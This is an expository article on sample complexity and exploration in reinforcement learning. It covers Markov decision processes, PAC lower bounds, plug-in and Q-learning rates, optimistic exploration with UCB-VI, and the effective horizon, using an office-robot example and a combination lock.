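# Sample cost and exploration in reinforcement learning with exponentially many states

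## States, policies, samples and what it means to learn

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, makes a series of decisions and learns by trying actions and collecting rewards. It has produced programs that play Go better than any person, robots that handle objects and, more recently, language models that reason (Li, *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

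An agent learns from trials. A trial can wear out a robot or take up an hour of someone's time, so researchers want to know how many trials an agent needs, a number they call the sample complexity. It depends heavily on how many different situations the agent can encounter. A robot in a small office may encounter a few hundred, while a program that reads text can encounter more than anyone could list. Much of the theory concerns what an agent can still achieve when there are too many situations to list.

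### The Markov decision process

The usual model of such a problem is the Markov decision process, which the mathematician Richard Bellman introduced in the 1950s. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, build the version with a fixed number of steps from five parts:

- **States.** A state describes everything about the current situation that bears on what happens next. There are S of them.
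- **Actions.** In every state the agent picks one of A actions.
- **Transitions.** After action a in state s, the next state s′ comes up with probability P(s′ | s, a).
- **Rewards.** Each state and action pays a number r(s, a) between 0 and 1.
- **Horizon.** The agent makes H decisions and then stops.

An episode is a run of H decisions. It begins in a starting state, which may be random. At each step the agent observes the state, chooses an action, collects the reward and moves to the next state. The transition probabilities and rewards may differ from step to step. In some formulations the process runs forever, and each later reward is multiplied by a further factor γ, a number below 1. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) then plays roughly the same role as H.

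*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011) uses the example of an office robot that moves around a ring of five places, including a mailroom, a hallway and the user's office, which are next to one another in that order. When the robot tries to move to the next place, it succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise stays where it is. It can also pick up mail in the mailroom and hand it over in the office. To simplify the arithmetic, we assume that picking up and handing over always work, that there is one letter, and that delivering it gives a reward of 1 while everything else gives 0. The state then has to record the robot's location, whether the letter is in the mailbox, and whether the robot is holding it.

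The state does not have to record how the robot got there. From the hallway, the next move succeeds with the same probability whether the robot has just arrived or has failed to move three times in a row. This is the Markov property, which means that once the present state is known, the past does not help predict the future. Whether the property holds depends on how the modeller defines the state, and adding information to the state can usually restore it. If the user minded letters waiting more than ten minutes, for example, the state would also have to include the waiting time. Boutilier and colleagues make this point and note that the added information increases the number of states.

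### Policies and their value

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for every state at every step. One policy for the robot is "pick up the letter, walk clockwise until you reach the office, and hand it over".

The value function Vₕ(s) of a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from step h to the end of the episode if it starts in state s and follows the policy. The Q-function Qₕ(s, a) is the expected total if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy.

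Suppose the robot starts in the mailroom with the letter still in the mailbox, and H = 5. Delivery takes four actions (one pickup, two successful moves, one handover), so the robot can afford a single failed move. It delivers in time with probability 0.972, and since delivery pays 1, that is also the value of the starting state under the best policy. The Q-function compares the possible first actions, with the best play after each:

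| First action | Q-value |
|---|---|
| Pick up the letter | 0.972 |
| Wait one step | 0.81 |
| Walk clockwise without the letter | 0.081 |

Waiting uses up the spare step, so both moves must then succeed, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The last figure is 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.081. If the robot leaves the mailroom, it no longer has time to come back and finish the job, so it can finish only if the move fails. That happens one time in ten and leaves the robot where waiting would have left it.

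That calculation is an instance of the Bellman equations, which tie the value of one step to the value of the next. For the best policy they read:

Qₕ(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₕ₊₁(s′), with the sum over all next states s′

Vₕ(s) = the largest Qₕ(s, a) over all actions a

After the last step no more reward can be collected, so the value there is 0. One can therefore fill in a table of values backwards, from step H to the first step. Choosing the action with the largest Q-value in every state at every step gives an optimal policy. Chen and colleagues recall the standard fact that at least one deterministic policy is best from every state and at every step simultaneously, so it makes sense to speak of "the best policy".

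If the transition probabilities are known, finding the best policy takes computing time but no trials, as *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin, 2024) points out. If they are unknown, the agent has to learn from trials, for example by making a move repeatedly to find out that it works nine times in ten.

### The learning goal

A learner that sees only a finite amount of random data can't promise the exact best policy. It can be unlucky, and even with ordinary luck its estimates will be a little off. The standard goal has an allowance for each of these. The learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a policy π̂ such that

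V(π̂) ≥ max V(π) − ε, with the maximum over all policies π in Π

V(π) is the expected total reward of an episode under policy π, averaged over the starting state, and the policy class Π is the set of policies the learner may choose from. Researchers call this goal "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. The sample complexity is the number of samples that suffices to meet it.

If ε = 0.05, δ = 0.01 and Π contains the best delivery policy, the robot's learner has to produce a policy that delivers the letter at least 92.2% of the time. If many engineers each trained such a robot from scratch, we would expect at most about one in a hundred to get a worse policy. Even a good policy sometimes fails to deliver because moves fail, and V already averages over those failures. The δ covers a separate kind of chance, bad luck in the training data, which can leave the learner with a bad policy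 permanently.

How strict a given ε is depends on the scale of the rewards. Chen and colleagues allow a reward of up to 1 at each step, so an episode's total can reach H, whereas Li scales rewards so that the total never exceeds 1. With a horizon of 100, an ε of 0.1 is a tenth of the possible range on Li's scale but a thousandth on Chen and colleagues' scale, which is a much stricter requirement.

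The learned policy is compared with the best policy in Π, which may not be the best policy overall. The two are the same if Π contains every possible policy. If Π is smaller, one can still assume that it contains an optimal policy, an assumption called realizability. Li does not make this assumption and seeks only the best policy in Π, which Li calls agnostic learning.

Reward that the agent earns or misses during training doesn't count toward this goal. The robot may wander for a thousand episodes as long as its final policy is good. When performance during training matters, researchers more often measure regret, which is the sum over training episodes of the gap between the best achievable value and the value of the policy the agent used. Small regret also leads to a good final policy, because a policy picked uniformly at random from those used in training has an expected gap equal to the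 total regret divided by the number of episodes.

### Three ways of getting data

How much a learner can find out from a given number of trials depends on what the environment lets it do between them.

In **online** learning, the agent picks a policy, runs it for a full episode, observes the result, and then picks another. Each time the robot tries handing over a letter to find out what happens, it must first get to the office with the letter. A physical robot, or a program that deals with real customers, normally has to learn this way.

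A **local simulator** lets the agent run ordinary episodes and also return to any state it has already visited and continue from there, much as a player reloads a saved game. *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (2023) calls this "local access", and calls learning from ordinary episodes alone "online access". The main advantage it gives for local access is that the agent can go straight to the states from which it has most to learn. Go-Explore, an algorithm for Atari games with rare rewards, relies on such returns. So does the Go program AlphaGo, which also uses them during matches. Mhammedi and colleagues study a stricter setting, in which the learner may reset during training but must end with a policy that works without the simulator.

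A **generative model** goes further. It is a simulator that accepts any state and action, including states the agent has never reached, and returns a random next state. The learner can ask a thousand times what happens when the robot tries to leave the hallway without ever sending it there. Chen and colleagues call this arrangement idealized and value it because it removes the problem of reaching a state and leaves only the problem of learning what happens there. The learner must be able to specify the state it is asking about, which is easy for a robot on a ring but much harder when the state is a photograph.

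A learner can use each arrangement to simulate the weaker ones. With a generative model, it can play out whole episodes one transition at a time, and with a local simulator, it can choose never to reset to an earlier state. So a problem that takes many samples with a generative model takes at least about as many online. But a method that works with a generative model may be useless to a robot that can only reach a state by acting.

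The meaning of "sample" depends on the setting and the paper. With a generative model, one sample is one transition, consisting of a state, an action, the reward and the next state. Li counts each online episode as one sample, and with a local simulator counts each run from the chosen state to the end of the episode as one sample. An online episode contains H transitions, so it corresponds to H samples from a generative model. Chen and colleagues count transitions online as well, so K episodes are K × H samples. Two papers can therefore report figures that differ by a factor of H for the same result.

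### How states multiply

If we describe only the robot's location and the mailbox, there are 5 × 2 = 10 states. Adding whether the robot holds the letter doubles this to 20. The full example of Boutilier and colleagues also includes whether the user has asked for coffee, whether the robot is carrying coffee, and how tidy the laboratory is on a five-point scale, which brings the total to 400. The description has grown only from two items to six, but the number of states has grown forty-fold.

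The number of states grows exponentially when a state consists of the values of several variables, which is how planning researchers usually define one, as in *Integrated Task and Motion Planning* (2020). Each added on/off variable doubles the number of states. Thirty such variables give 2³⁰ states, a little over a billion. An agent that visited one state per second would need 34 years to visit them all, and with sixty variables it would need about 37 billion years. Researchers still call this growth "the curse of dimensionality", Bellman's phrase.

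Thirty is a small number of variables. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible pictures of 100 by 100 black or white pixels, a number with more than 3,000 digits. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If its vocabulary holds 50,000 tokens, the number of different 100-token texts has 470 digits. Most of these pictures are noise and most of these texts are gibberish, so the raw counts overstate what an agent will come across, but there are still far too many sensible ones to list.

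When there are 20 states, a policy or a Q-function can simply be stored in a table with one row per state. With 2³⁰ states the table is unwieldy, but the bigger problem is that what the learner finds out in one row has no effect on any other row, and in a large environment it may never meet the same state twice. Li treats this difficulty as central to the subject. The rule behind the thirty switches may be as short as "button 7 flips switch 7", but a table cannot represent the rule itself and would have to record its consequences separately for each of about a billion states.

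So practitioners replace the table with function approximation, a formula with far fewer adjustable numbers than there are states. Today the formula is usually a neural network, whose adjustable numbers are its weights. The network takes a description of the state as input and returns action probabilities or Q-values. If it returns action probabilities, each setting of the weights defines a policy, and these policies make up the class Π. When the learner adjusts the weights after one state, the network's output also changes in many others, including states the agent has never seen. This is the appeal of function approximation, but it can also cause errors, because two states that the network represents in nearly the same way may call for opposite actions. And if no setting of the weights comes close to an optimal policy, a learner can meet its goal exactly and still deliver very few letters.

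## Why random transitions must be sampled many times

A learner that keeps a table has to fill in each row from samples of that row alone. If transitions are random, one sample per row isn't enough, and researchers now know almost exactly how many are. The argument is easiest to follow for a learner with a generative model, which never has to find its way to a state. It has four premises:

1. Telling a 50% chance from a chance of 50% + ε takes about 1/ε² trials.
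2. An environment can contain about S × A state-action pairs that look alike, one of which is better by a margin of about ε.
3. A policy within ε of the best has to use that pair.
4. Trying one pair reveals nothing about any other.

If all four hold, the learner has to try every pair about 1/ε² times, which makes about SA/ε² samples in total.

### Telling two coins apart

Suppose one coin lands heads 50% of the time and another 60%, so that ε = 0.1. In 100 flips, the fair coin averages 50 heads and the other averages 60, and each count typically differs from its average by about 5. Someone who calls a coin biased whenever it gives more than 55 heads will be wrong about one time in six. In 400 flips, the averages are 200 and 240 and the typical deviation is only 10, so a cutoff of 220 heads gives the wrong answer about one time in fifty.

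The gap between the expected numbers of heads grows in proportion to the number of flips, while the typical deviation grows only with the square root of that number. The number of flips needed therefore scales as 1/ε² rather than 1/ε, so halving ε quadruples it.

No better rule avoids this. Chen and colleagues compare the two coins using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how quickly flips of one coin become implausible as flips of the other. The divergence is at most 4ε² per flip and adds up over independent flips. Fano's lemma, a result from information theory, converts the total into a minimum error rate. With ten flips and ε = 0.1, the total is at most 0.4, and any rule will misjudge one of the two coins at least 27% of the time. The lemma also shows that the number of flips needed grows with log(1/δ), so cutting the failure rate δ from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 only about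 doubles it.

### Hiding the better action

*Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) builds an environment out of such coins. In a simplified version, the agent starts at the root of a tree, where each action always leads down its own branch. Most of the S states are leaves. At a leaf, every action leads with equal probability to a good state, which gives a reward of 1, or a bad state, which gives none. The exception is one action at one leaf, which leads to the good state with probability 1/2 + 2ε but can't be distinguished from the others in advance.

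The best policy goes to that leaf and takes that action, which gives it a value of 1/2 + 2ε. Every other gamble has value 1/2. A policy whose value is less than ε below the best must therefore take the special gamble more than half the time, and no policy can do that for two different gambles.

Suppose the learner runs in a blank version of the environment, where every gamble is fair. The policy it outputs favours at most one gamble, so for nearly every gamble, the learner usually favours something else. Now suppose one of these gambles, say action 3 at leaf 500, is made slightly better and the learner runs again. This time it must favour that gamble with probability at least 1 − δ. Only the samples of action 3 at leaf 500 can change its output, because all the other data are distributed as before. If the learner took far fewer than log(1/δ)/ε² samples there, the two environments would produce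 nearly the same data and the output would rarely change.

The same reasoning applies to each of the roughly S × A gambles. Since the learner doesn't know which gamble, if any, is special, it has to sample nearly all of them about log(1/δ)/ε² times each before it can safely stop.

With ε = 0.1, each state-action pair needs about 100 samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. A problem with 4 actions and 20 on/off state variables has 2²⁰ states (about a million), so it needs about 4 × 10⁸ samples in total. With 20 more variables, it has 2⁴⁰ states and needs about 4 × 10¹⁴ samples. A simulator that returned a million transitions per second would take seven minutes for the smaller problem and fourteen years for the larger one.

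### Where the horizon comes in

The gamble above gives a reward only once. In the full version, the good state gives a reward of 1 at every step for the rest of the episode, so a win can bring a total reward close to H. An advantage of only about ε/H in the odds then matters, and detecting it takes about H²/ε² tries. The better gamble is also available at only one step, and the agent can choose how long to wait before entering the tree, so it has about H times as many similar-looking gambles to check. Multiplying these factors, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues obtain a lower bound of about SAH³/ε² episodes for online learners. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, the agent doesn't have to find the right step, and the bound falls to about SAH²/ε².

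The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) reports that online algorithms also achieve the rate of SAH³/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors, so the lower bound is tight up to those factors when transitions differ by step. An online learner must reach the states it needs to sample, and it can do so by treating what it hasn't yet tried as promising.

For processes that never end, the formula uses the discount factor γ in place of H. With γ = 0.99, a reward 69 steps away counts for about half as much as an immediate one. A reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), or 100. Chen and colleagues call 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon. Learning a near-optimal policy with a generative model takes about SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) transitions. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, which is one per cent of the largest possible total, this is about a million transitions per state-action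 pair, ignoring constant factors.

The third power comes from how errors build up. Suppose the learner estimates a policy's value from N samples of each pair. At every step it misjudges the average value of the next state, and because values range up to 1/(1 − γ), this error could be about 1/((1 − γ)√N). Roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps matter, so the errors could add up to 1/((1 − γ)²√N). Setting this total equal to ε gives N = 1/((1 − γ)⁴ε²), which has a fourth power instead of a third.

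That estimate is too pessimistic, because the value of the next state can't vary over its full range at every step. The total reward of a run never exceeds 1/(1 − γ), so its variance, which is the sum of the contributions from each step, is at most 1/(1 − γ)². If about 1/(1 − γ) steps contribute, each adds at most about 1/(1 − γ) on average. Redoing the sum with this smaller figure removes one factor of the horizon.

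Chen and colleagues show that no further factor can be removed, using an environment simpler than the tree. Every state but one gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent spends there. Each action has a small risk of moving the agent to the remaining state, which gives no reward and has no exit. In each state, one action has a slightly smaller risk than the others. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, their formulas give risks of 0.337% and 0.300% per step, and values of 75 and 77. Trying one action about 25,000 times only brings the typical error in its estimated risk down to the difference between the two risks.

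Under the different ways of counting samples and scaling rewards, the formulas are:

| Setting | One sample | Largest reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, H steps | an episode | 1 per step | SAH³/ε² |
| Online, H steps | an episode | 1 per episode | SAH/ε² |
| Generative model, H steps | a transition | 1 per step | SAH⁴/ε² |
| Generative model, discounted | a transition | 1 per step | SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) |

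The top two rows describe the same problem. Dividing all rewards by H turns an error of ε into ε/H, which removes two factors of H from the formula. The third row has an extra factor of H because it counts transitions instead of episodes. The discounted row has a third power where the row above it has a fourth because the discounted model uses the same transition probabilities at every step, while the H-step model has a separate set for each.

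The goals differ as well. With a generative model, Chen and colleagues require a policy that is within ε of the best from every state. If the goal were an average over a million starting states, one slightly wrong action in one state would hardly matter, so hiding a single action would not prove that many samples are needed. Darwiche Domingues and colleagues avoid this difficulty by starting every episode in the same state and letting the agent choose its leaf.

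### Fewer samples than unknowns

A full description of the environment needs, for every state and action, the probability of each possible next state. That makes S²A numbers, far more than the samples the learner collects:

| With 4 actions and ε = 0.1 | 2²⁰ states | 2⁴⁰ states |
|---|---|---|
| State-action pairs | 4 × 10⁶ | 4 × 10¹² |
| Samples, at 100 per pair | 4 × 10⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁴ |
| Numbers in the transition table | 4 × 10¹² | 5 × 10²⁴ |

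The learner can use fewer than one sample per unknown transition probability, unless it needs the probabilities themselves. The Bellman equations use them only to compute the average value of the next state, Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′), which is a single number per state-action pair, and an average can be estimated from few samples. A poll of a thousand voters measures a candidate's support to within about three points whether the country has one million voters or a hundred million. Similarly, a hundred sampled next states give the average value about equally well whether there are a thousand states or a trillion.

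The simplest method that exploits this is the plug-in method. The learner samples N next states for each state-action pair, treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities, and solves the Bellman equations for this estimated environment. With N = 100 and a million states, each estimated row has at most 100 nonzero entries. The row can be a very poor description of where the agent might go next, but the resulting policy can still be close to the best.

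The polling argument assumes that the learner fixed the value function V before seeing the data. The plug-in method computes V from the same samples that it then averages over, so a policy may look best in the estimated environment partly because of lucky errors. In their proof, Chen and colleagues take one state at a time and replace it with a dead end that gives a fixed reward per step. The values in the altered environment don't depend on the samples from that state, so the polling argument applies to them. If the reward is set so that the state keeps its original value, every other value also stays the same. The samples from the state can then influence V only through the size of this reward, so it is enough to apply the argument to a fine grid of possible rewards. With a finite horizon, this replacement is unnecessary because the learner computes values backwards, and the values from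 the next step onwards don't depend on the samples from the current one.

### What researchers settled last

It took more than a decade to show that the plug-in method works when data are scarce. Azar and colleagues proved in 2013 that it reaches the SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) rate, but only for total sample sizes of at least about S²A/(1 − γ)². In that range the learner has at least as many samples as there are unknowns, so the proof did not cover the smaller sample sizes where the saving matters. Agarwal and colleagues later lowered the threshold to SA/(1 − γ)². Gen Li and others then removed it for a version of the method that adds a little random noise to the rewards. A 2025 proof showed that the noise is unnecessary, and the monograph by Chen and colleagues, dated November 2026, gives another proof without it. The guarantee now holds with at least about 1/(1 − γ) samples per pair, which is 100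 samples when γ = 0.99. With fewer, no method can reliably do better than a random guess.

The known upper bounds still either had extra logarithmic factors, which grew with the horizon or with 1/ε, or held only for small ε. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (Zurek and Chen, November 2026) removes both limitations. It shows that the plug-in method needs about SA · log(SA/δ)/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples for every meaningful ε, and it proves a lower bound of the same form. Instead of using a grid of payments, Zurek and Chen check only two endpoints, which is enough because a certain error term only increases as the payment rises. They also report gaps in the 2013 proof that researchers had cited for the lower bound, and give a new proof.

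Their lower bound covers learners that decide in advance how many samples to draw from each pair. A learner that chooses each query based on earlier answers might need fewer samples. The known lower bound for such learners has the same form, with log(1/δ) in place of log(SA/δ). With a million states, 4 actions and δ = 0.01, this allows only about a fourfold reduction.

Zurek and Chen also settle how many samples are needed when the goal is the long-run average reward per step, with no discounting and no final step. The number is about SA · B · log(SA/δ)/ε², where B is a limit on how much more total reward an optimal agent can collect by starting in the best state rather than the worst. They write H for this quantity, but it is not the number of steps in an episode. The result assumes that no mistake can permanently cut the agent off from the better part of the environment. B plays the role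 that the horizon plays in other settings, since it measures how much reward the agent can lose after a bad transition before it recovers.

All of these results are exact only up to constant factors, which are large. The upper and lower bounds that Zurek and Chen prove for the discounted case are about a hundred million times apart. The bounds show how the number of samples needed grows with S, A, the horizon and ε, but they are not useful for predicting how many a particular project will need. The same caution applies to the figures of 4 × 10⁸ and 4 × 10¹⁴ above.

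### Learning without a model

The plug-in method is model-based, meaning that the learner first estimates how the environment behaves and then plans. Model-free methods skip the estimate. The best known is Q-learning, which stores one number Q(s, a) per pair and adjusts it after each sample:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − η) · Q(s, a) + η · (r + γ · the largest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)

Here η is a learning rate between 0 and 1. With 2²⁰ states and 4 actions, Q-learning stores 4 million numbers, while the plug-in method stores up to 4 × 10⁸ observed transitions.

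Q-learning uses less memory than the plug-in method but needs more samples. Chen and colleagues put the number at about SA/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) transitions. This is more than the plug-in method needs by a factor of the effective horizon, or 100 times as many when γ = 0.99. A better proof could not remove this factor, because with the usual learning rates, Q-learning needs it in an environment with just four states and two actions.

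They attribute the loss to the step that takes the largest Q-value. Suppose two actions are both worth exactly 0, and the learner's estimate of each is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average, but the larger of the two is +1 three times out of four, so its average is 0.5. Q-learning repeatedly uses such overestimates to update its other estimates. With only one action, there is no maximum to take, and the corresponding method matches the best possible rate, which supports this explanation. It is still an open question whether a model-free method can match the plug-in method for every sample size while still using less memory.

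An estimated model also lets the learner plan again without collecting new data if the reward changes, although making the data good enough for every possible reward requires an extra factor of S in the number of samples.

### When the premises fail

The argument is a worst case, and each of its premises can fail in a real environment.

Suppose first that nothing is random, so that an action taken in a given state always leads to the same next state. One sample of each state-action pair then reveals the transitions completely, and with known rewards the learner can compute the exact best policy from SA samples. The factor of 1/ε² and the powers of the effective horizon disappear. In the tree, each gamble now either always leads to the good state or never does, so one try is enough to find out which. With 4 actions, this takes about 4 × 10⁶ samples at 2²⁰ states, a hundred times fewer than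 before, but still about 4 × 10¹² at 2⁴⁰ states. Randomness is why the learner must sample each pair many times, but even without it the learner must try every pair, because any one of them might be the good one.

Many environments lie between these two cases. The number of trials needed to measure a probability p to a given precision is proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 50%. The office robot's moves work 90% of the time, so measuring that probability takes about a third as many trials as measuring a fair coin's probability of heads to the same precision.

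Near-ties may also be rare. For the robot, picking up the letter first is worth 0.972 and walking off without it is worth 0.081, so a handful of trials is enough to tell the two apart. By the coin argument, ruling out an action that is worse by Δ takes about 1/Δ² tries, so a gap of 0.5 takes about 4 tries and a gap of 0.1 takes about 100. Steier notes that bounds based on these gaps can be much smaller than the worst-case ones when the best policy is well separated from the alternatives. But the learner has to estimate the gaps as it samples, dropping each action once it is clearly worse, so it can't know in advance how many tries it will need.

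The tree lets the agent go to any leaf, so any leaf could matter. In other environments, most state-action pairs don't matter. If the agent starts in a fixed state and reaches some states by chance only once in a million episodes, a bad choice in those states barely lowers its average return. In such an environment, a learner with a generative model that samples every pair equally often wastes most of its samples on rarely reached states.

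The most important assumption is that trying one state-action pair reveals nothing about the others. Tabular methods make this assumption, and the lower bounds depend on it, since any of the S × A pairs may be the special one and no pattern connects them. If the learner knew that the same action was better at every leaf, it could pool its samples from different leaves and would have only 4 gambles to compare. At ε = 0.1 that takes about 400 samples, whether there are 2²⁰ states or 2⁴⁰.

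## How a learner reaches the states it needs to sample

Without a generative model, a learner can sample a state only by reaching it, and at the start it doesn't know which actions lead where, so it has to spend some of its episodes finding routes.

Exploration means choosing actions for what they reveal, and exploitation means choosing the actions that look best on the data so far. The two compete for the same episodes. If the office robot knows a route that delivers the letter 70% of the time, trying another may mean a failed delivery, but the robot can't find a better route without trying others. A learner judged only on its final policy still has to decide where to explore, and a poor method of deciding can require an enormous number of episodes.

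### The combination lock

Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, illustrate the danger with a classic example, the combination lock. An agent must pass through 50 rooms in a row, each with two buttons. One button opens the door to the next room. The other drops the agent into a pit, where it stays until the episode ends. The only reward is 1, for pressing the correct button in all 50 rooms. With H = 50, this environment has only 52 states.

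Nothing in this environment is random, so a learner with a generative model needs one query per button, or 100 in all. An online learner that presses buttons at random gets through with probability 1/2⁵⁰, or about once in 10¹⁵ episodes. At a million episodes per second, the first success takes 36 years on average.

Few practical learners act entirely at random. Under a common rule called ε-greedy, the agent takes a random action with some small probability ε (unrelated to the error ε) and otherwise takes the action with the largest estimated Q-value. This doesn't help in the lock, because the estimates don't indicate which action to take. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2018) explains that in a similar lock, a Q-learning table that starts at zero stays at zero until the agent completes the whole sequence by luck, so the agent learns nothing from earlier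 episodes.

A learner that remembers which buttons it has tried does far better than random play. In each room, it presses the button that worked before or, if it doesn't know of one, a button it hasn't tried. An episode fails only when the learner presses a wrong button for the first time, which can happen at most 50 times, so the lock opens by the 51st episode. With H rooms, this learner needs at most H + 1 episodes, while random play needs about 2ᴴ.

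Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, showed that learning from scratch is no longer exponential in such problems after a simple change to the task's representation or the initial estimates. In the lock, one can start every Q-value at 1, the largest possible total reward, instead of 0. An untried button then looks as good as a win, and a fall into the pit lowers the value of the button that caused it. Greedy choice then produces the systematic search by itself.

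Researchers still use locks as tests. In *ReversedQ* (2026), the learner's first action leads into one of two locks, with a reward of 0.25 at the end of one and 1 at the end of the other. A learner that always follows its current estimates may open the lock with the smaller reward and then return to it forever, because it has no evidence that the other gives any reward.

### Optimism, step by step

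Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, turned the idea of high initial estimates into an algorithm that can also cope with random transitions. They named it UCB-VI, for "upper confidence bound value iteration". The version that Foster and Rakhlin present assumes that the learner knows the rewards, that an episode's total is at most 1, and that the learner will run K episodes. Before each episode it does the following:

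1. It counts how often the agent has taken action a in state s at step h. Call this number Nₕ(s, a).
2. It estimates each transition probability P̂ₕ(s′ | s, a) as the share of those visits that led to s′.
3. It computes a bonus bₕ(s, a) = 2√(log(2SAHK/δ) / Nₕ(s, a)), which is large for rarely tried actions.
4. It plans backwards from step H with the Bellman equations, using the estimated probabilities and adding the bonus:
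 Q̄ₕ(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P̂ₕ(s′ | s, a) · V̄ₕ₊₁(s′) + bₕ(s, a), or 1 if that is smaller.
 V̄ₕ(s) is the largest Q̄ₕ(s, a) over all actions. An untried action gets the value 1.
5. It runs one episode, taking the action with the largest Q̄ in every state, and adds the new transitions to its data.

Without the bonus, this would be the plug-in method from the previous section, repeated after every episode. The bonus is inversely proportional to the square root of the visit count, so after 100 visits it is a tenth of its size after one.

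In the 50-room lock, with K = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, a button's bonus drops below 1 after 93 presses. If the learner knows that the pit gives no reward, a wrong button's optimistic value is just its bonus, while the right button's never falls below 1. The learner therefore presses each wrong button at most 93 times, and at most 4,650 of the 10,000 episodes fail. This limit is far higher than one failure per room, or 50 in total, because UCB-VI allows for random outcomes, where a button that fails once might still open the door nine times in ten.

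### Why optimism cannot mislead for long

A learner can get stuck with an estimate that is too low. If a door fails to open on the robot's first two tries and the robot concludes that it never opens, the robot stops trying and never collects the data that would correct the mistake. When an estimate is too high, the learner acts on it and the results bring it down.

The proof first shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the optimistic values never fall below the true values of the best policy. It works backwards from the end of the episode, where both values are 0. Suppose that V̄ₕ₊₁ is at least as large as the true best value in every state. Then planning with V̄ₕ₊₁ instead of the true best values can only raise the estimated average of the next state's value. The observed frequencies may give the wrong average, but by the polling argument the error is at most the bonus. Adding the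 bonus therefore keeps Q̄ₕ at or above the true value.

The policy used in an episode therefore falls short of the best policy by at most the gap between its optimistic and actual values. That gap comes from the bonuses, and from similar estimation errors, at the state-action pairs the policy visits. So a policy can be far from the best only if it visits pairs with large bonuses, and each visit shrinks those bonuses.

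We can bound the total, leaving out constants and logarithms. A pair that the agent visits n times at a given step contributes 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n, which is less than 2√n. K episodes contain KH visits, spread over SAH combinations of state, action and step. The total is largest, about 2√(SAH × KH) = 2H√(SAK), when the visits are spread evenly. The average shortfall per episode is therefore at most about H√(SA/K), which drops below ε after about SAH²/ε² episodes.

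This is H times the best possible rate on this reward scale. Azar and colleagues remove the extra factor of H by basing the bonus on how much the next state's estimated value varies, instead of on its full possible range. The limit on a run's total reward makes this possible, as it did with a generative model.

With the better bonus, UCB-VI eventually needs no more transitions than a learner with a generative model, up to logarithmic factors, which Chen and colleagues call somewhat surprising. UCB-VI has to walk to every state it samples, but mistakes matter least in the states that are hardest to reach.

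The guarantee reaches the best rate only after about S³AH³ episodes, which for the 52-state lock would be 3.5 × 10¹⁰. Chen and colleagues report that later model-based algorithms achieve the best rate even when data are scarce. Posterior sampling also works, and Azar and colleagues describe it as a practical competitor to optimism. The learner keeps a probability distribution over possible environments, draws one environment at random before each episode, and follows the policy that would be best in that environment.

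All these algorithms make the cost polynomial in S, A and H, but none removes the factor of S, so they don't help in, say, a tree where every path leads to new states.

### Why random exploration often works anyway

Deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks in place of tables, mostly does not use such methods. UCB-VI needs visit counts, which are nearly all 0 or 1 when the states are images. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026), modern deep algorithms rely on various heuristics instead, and nobody yet knows how to explore in a way that guarantees stability, safety and efficient learning together.

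Two of the most widely used algorithms, DQN and PPO, explore more or less at random. DQN is Q-learning with a network in place of the table, and it uses the ε-greedy rule. PPO trains a network that outputs action probabilities and explores by sampling from them, and early in training they are typically close to uniform. Both algorithms would fail in the lock, but they learn to play many video games well.

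Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, studied 155 environments with no random transitions and horizons of 10 to 200 steps. Of these, 67 came from Atari games, 55 from Procgen (a set of computer-generated games) and 33 from MiniGrid (small worlds made of square cells). The researchers used a program to list every state of each environment, up to tens of millions, so they could calculate the best policy exactly and check whether an algorithm had found it.

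They then calculated the Q-function of the random policy, which gives the expected total reward if the agent takes a particular action now and presses buttons at random for the rest of the episode. In 104 of the 155 environments, always choosing the action with the largest such value was optimal. A learner could play perfectly there by finding out which action is best for an agent that will play badly afterwards. PPO, given 5 million steps in each environment, mostly succeeded in those:

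| Acting greedily on the random policy's Q-function | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| is optimal (104 environments) | 80 | 24 |
| is not optimal (51 environments) | 15 | 36 |

PPO solved 77% of the environments that had the property and 29% of those that lacked it. The 24 failures in the first row show that the property isn't sufficient, because the difference in value between actions can be too small to detect. In the first room of the combination lock, pressing the right button and then playing randomly gives an average reward of 1/2⁴⁹, while pressing the wrong one gives 0. Acting greedily on these values is optimal, but a learner would need hundreds of trillions of random episodes to notice the difference.

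### The effective horizon

To account for this, Laidlaw and colleagues define a measure that also includes how many random episodes it takes to see which action is better. They base it on a simple algorithm, Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP), which chooses the action for one step of the episode at a time. At each step, GORP tries every possible sequence of the next k actions m times. Each trial plays the actions already chosen, then the k actions, then random ones until the episode ends. GORP then keeps the first action of the sequence with the highest average total reward.

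There are H steps to settle, Aᵏ sequences for each, m episodes per sequence and H transitions per episode, so GORP uses H²Aᵏm transitions. The effective horizon E, which Laidlaw and colleagues write as H, combines k and m into one exponent:

E = k + log m / log A, so that H²Aᵏm = H²Aᴱ

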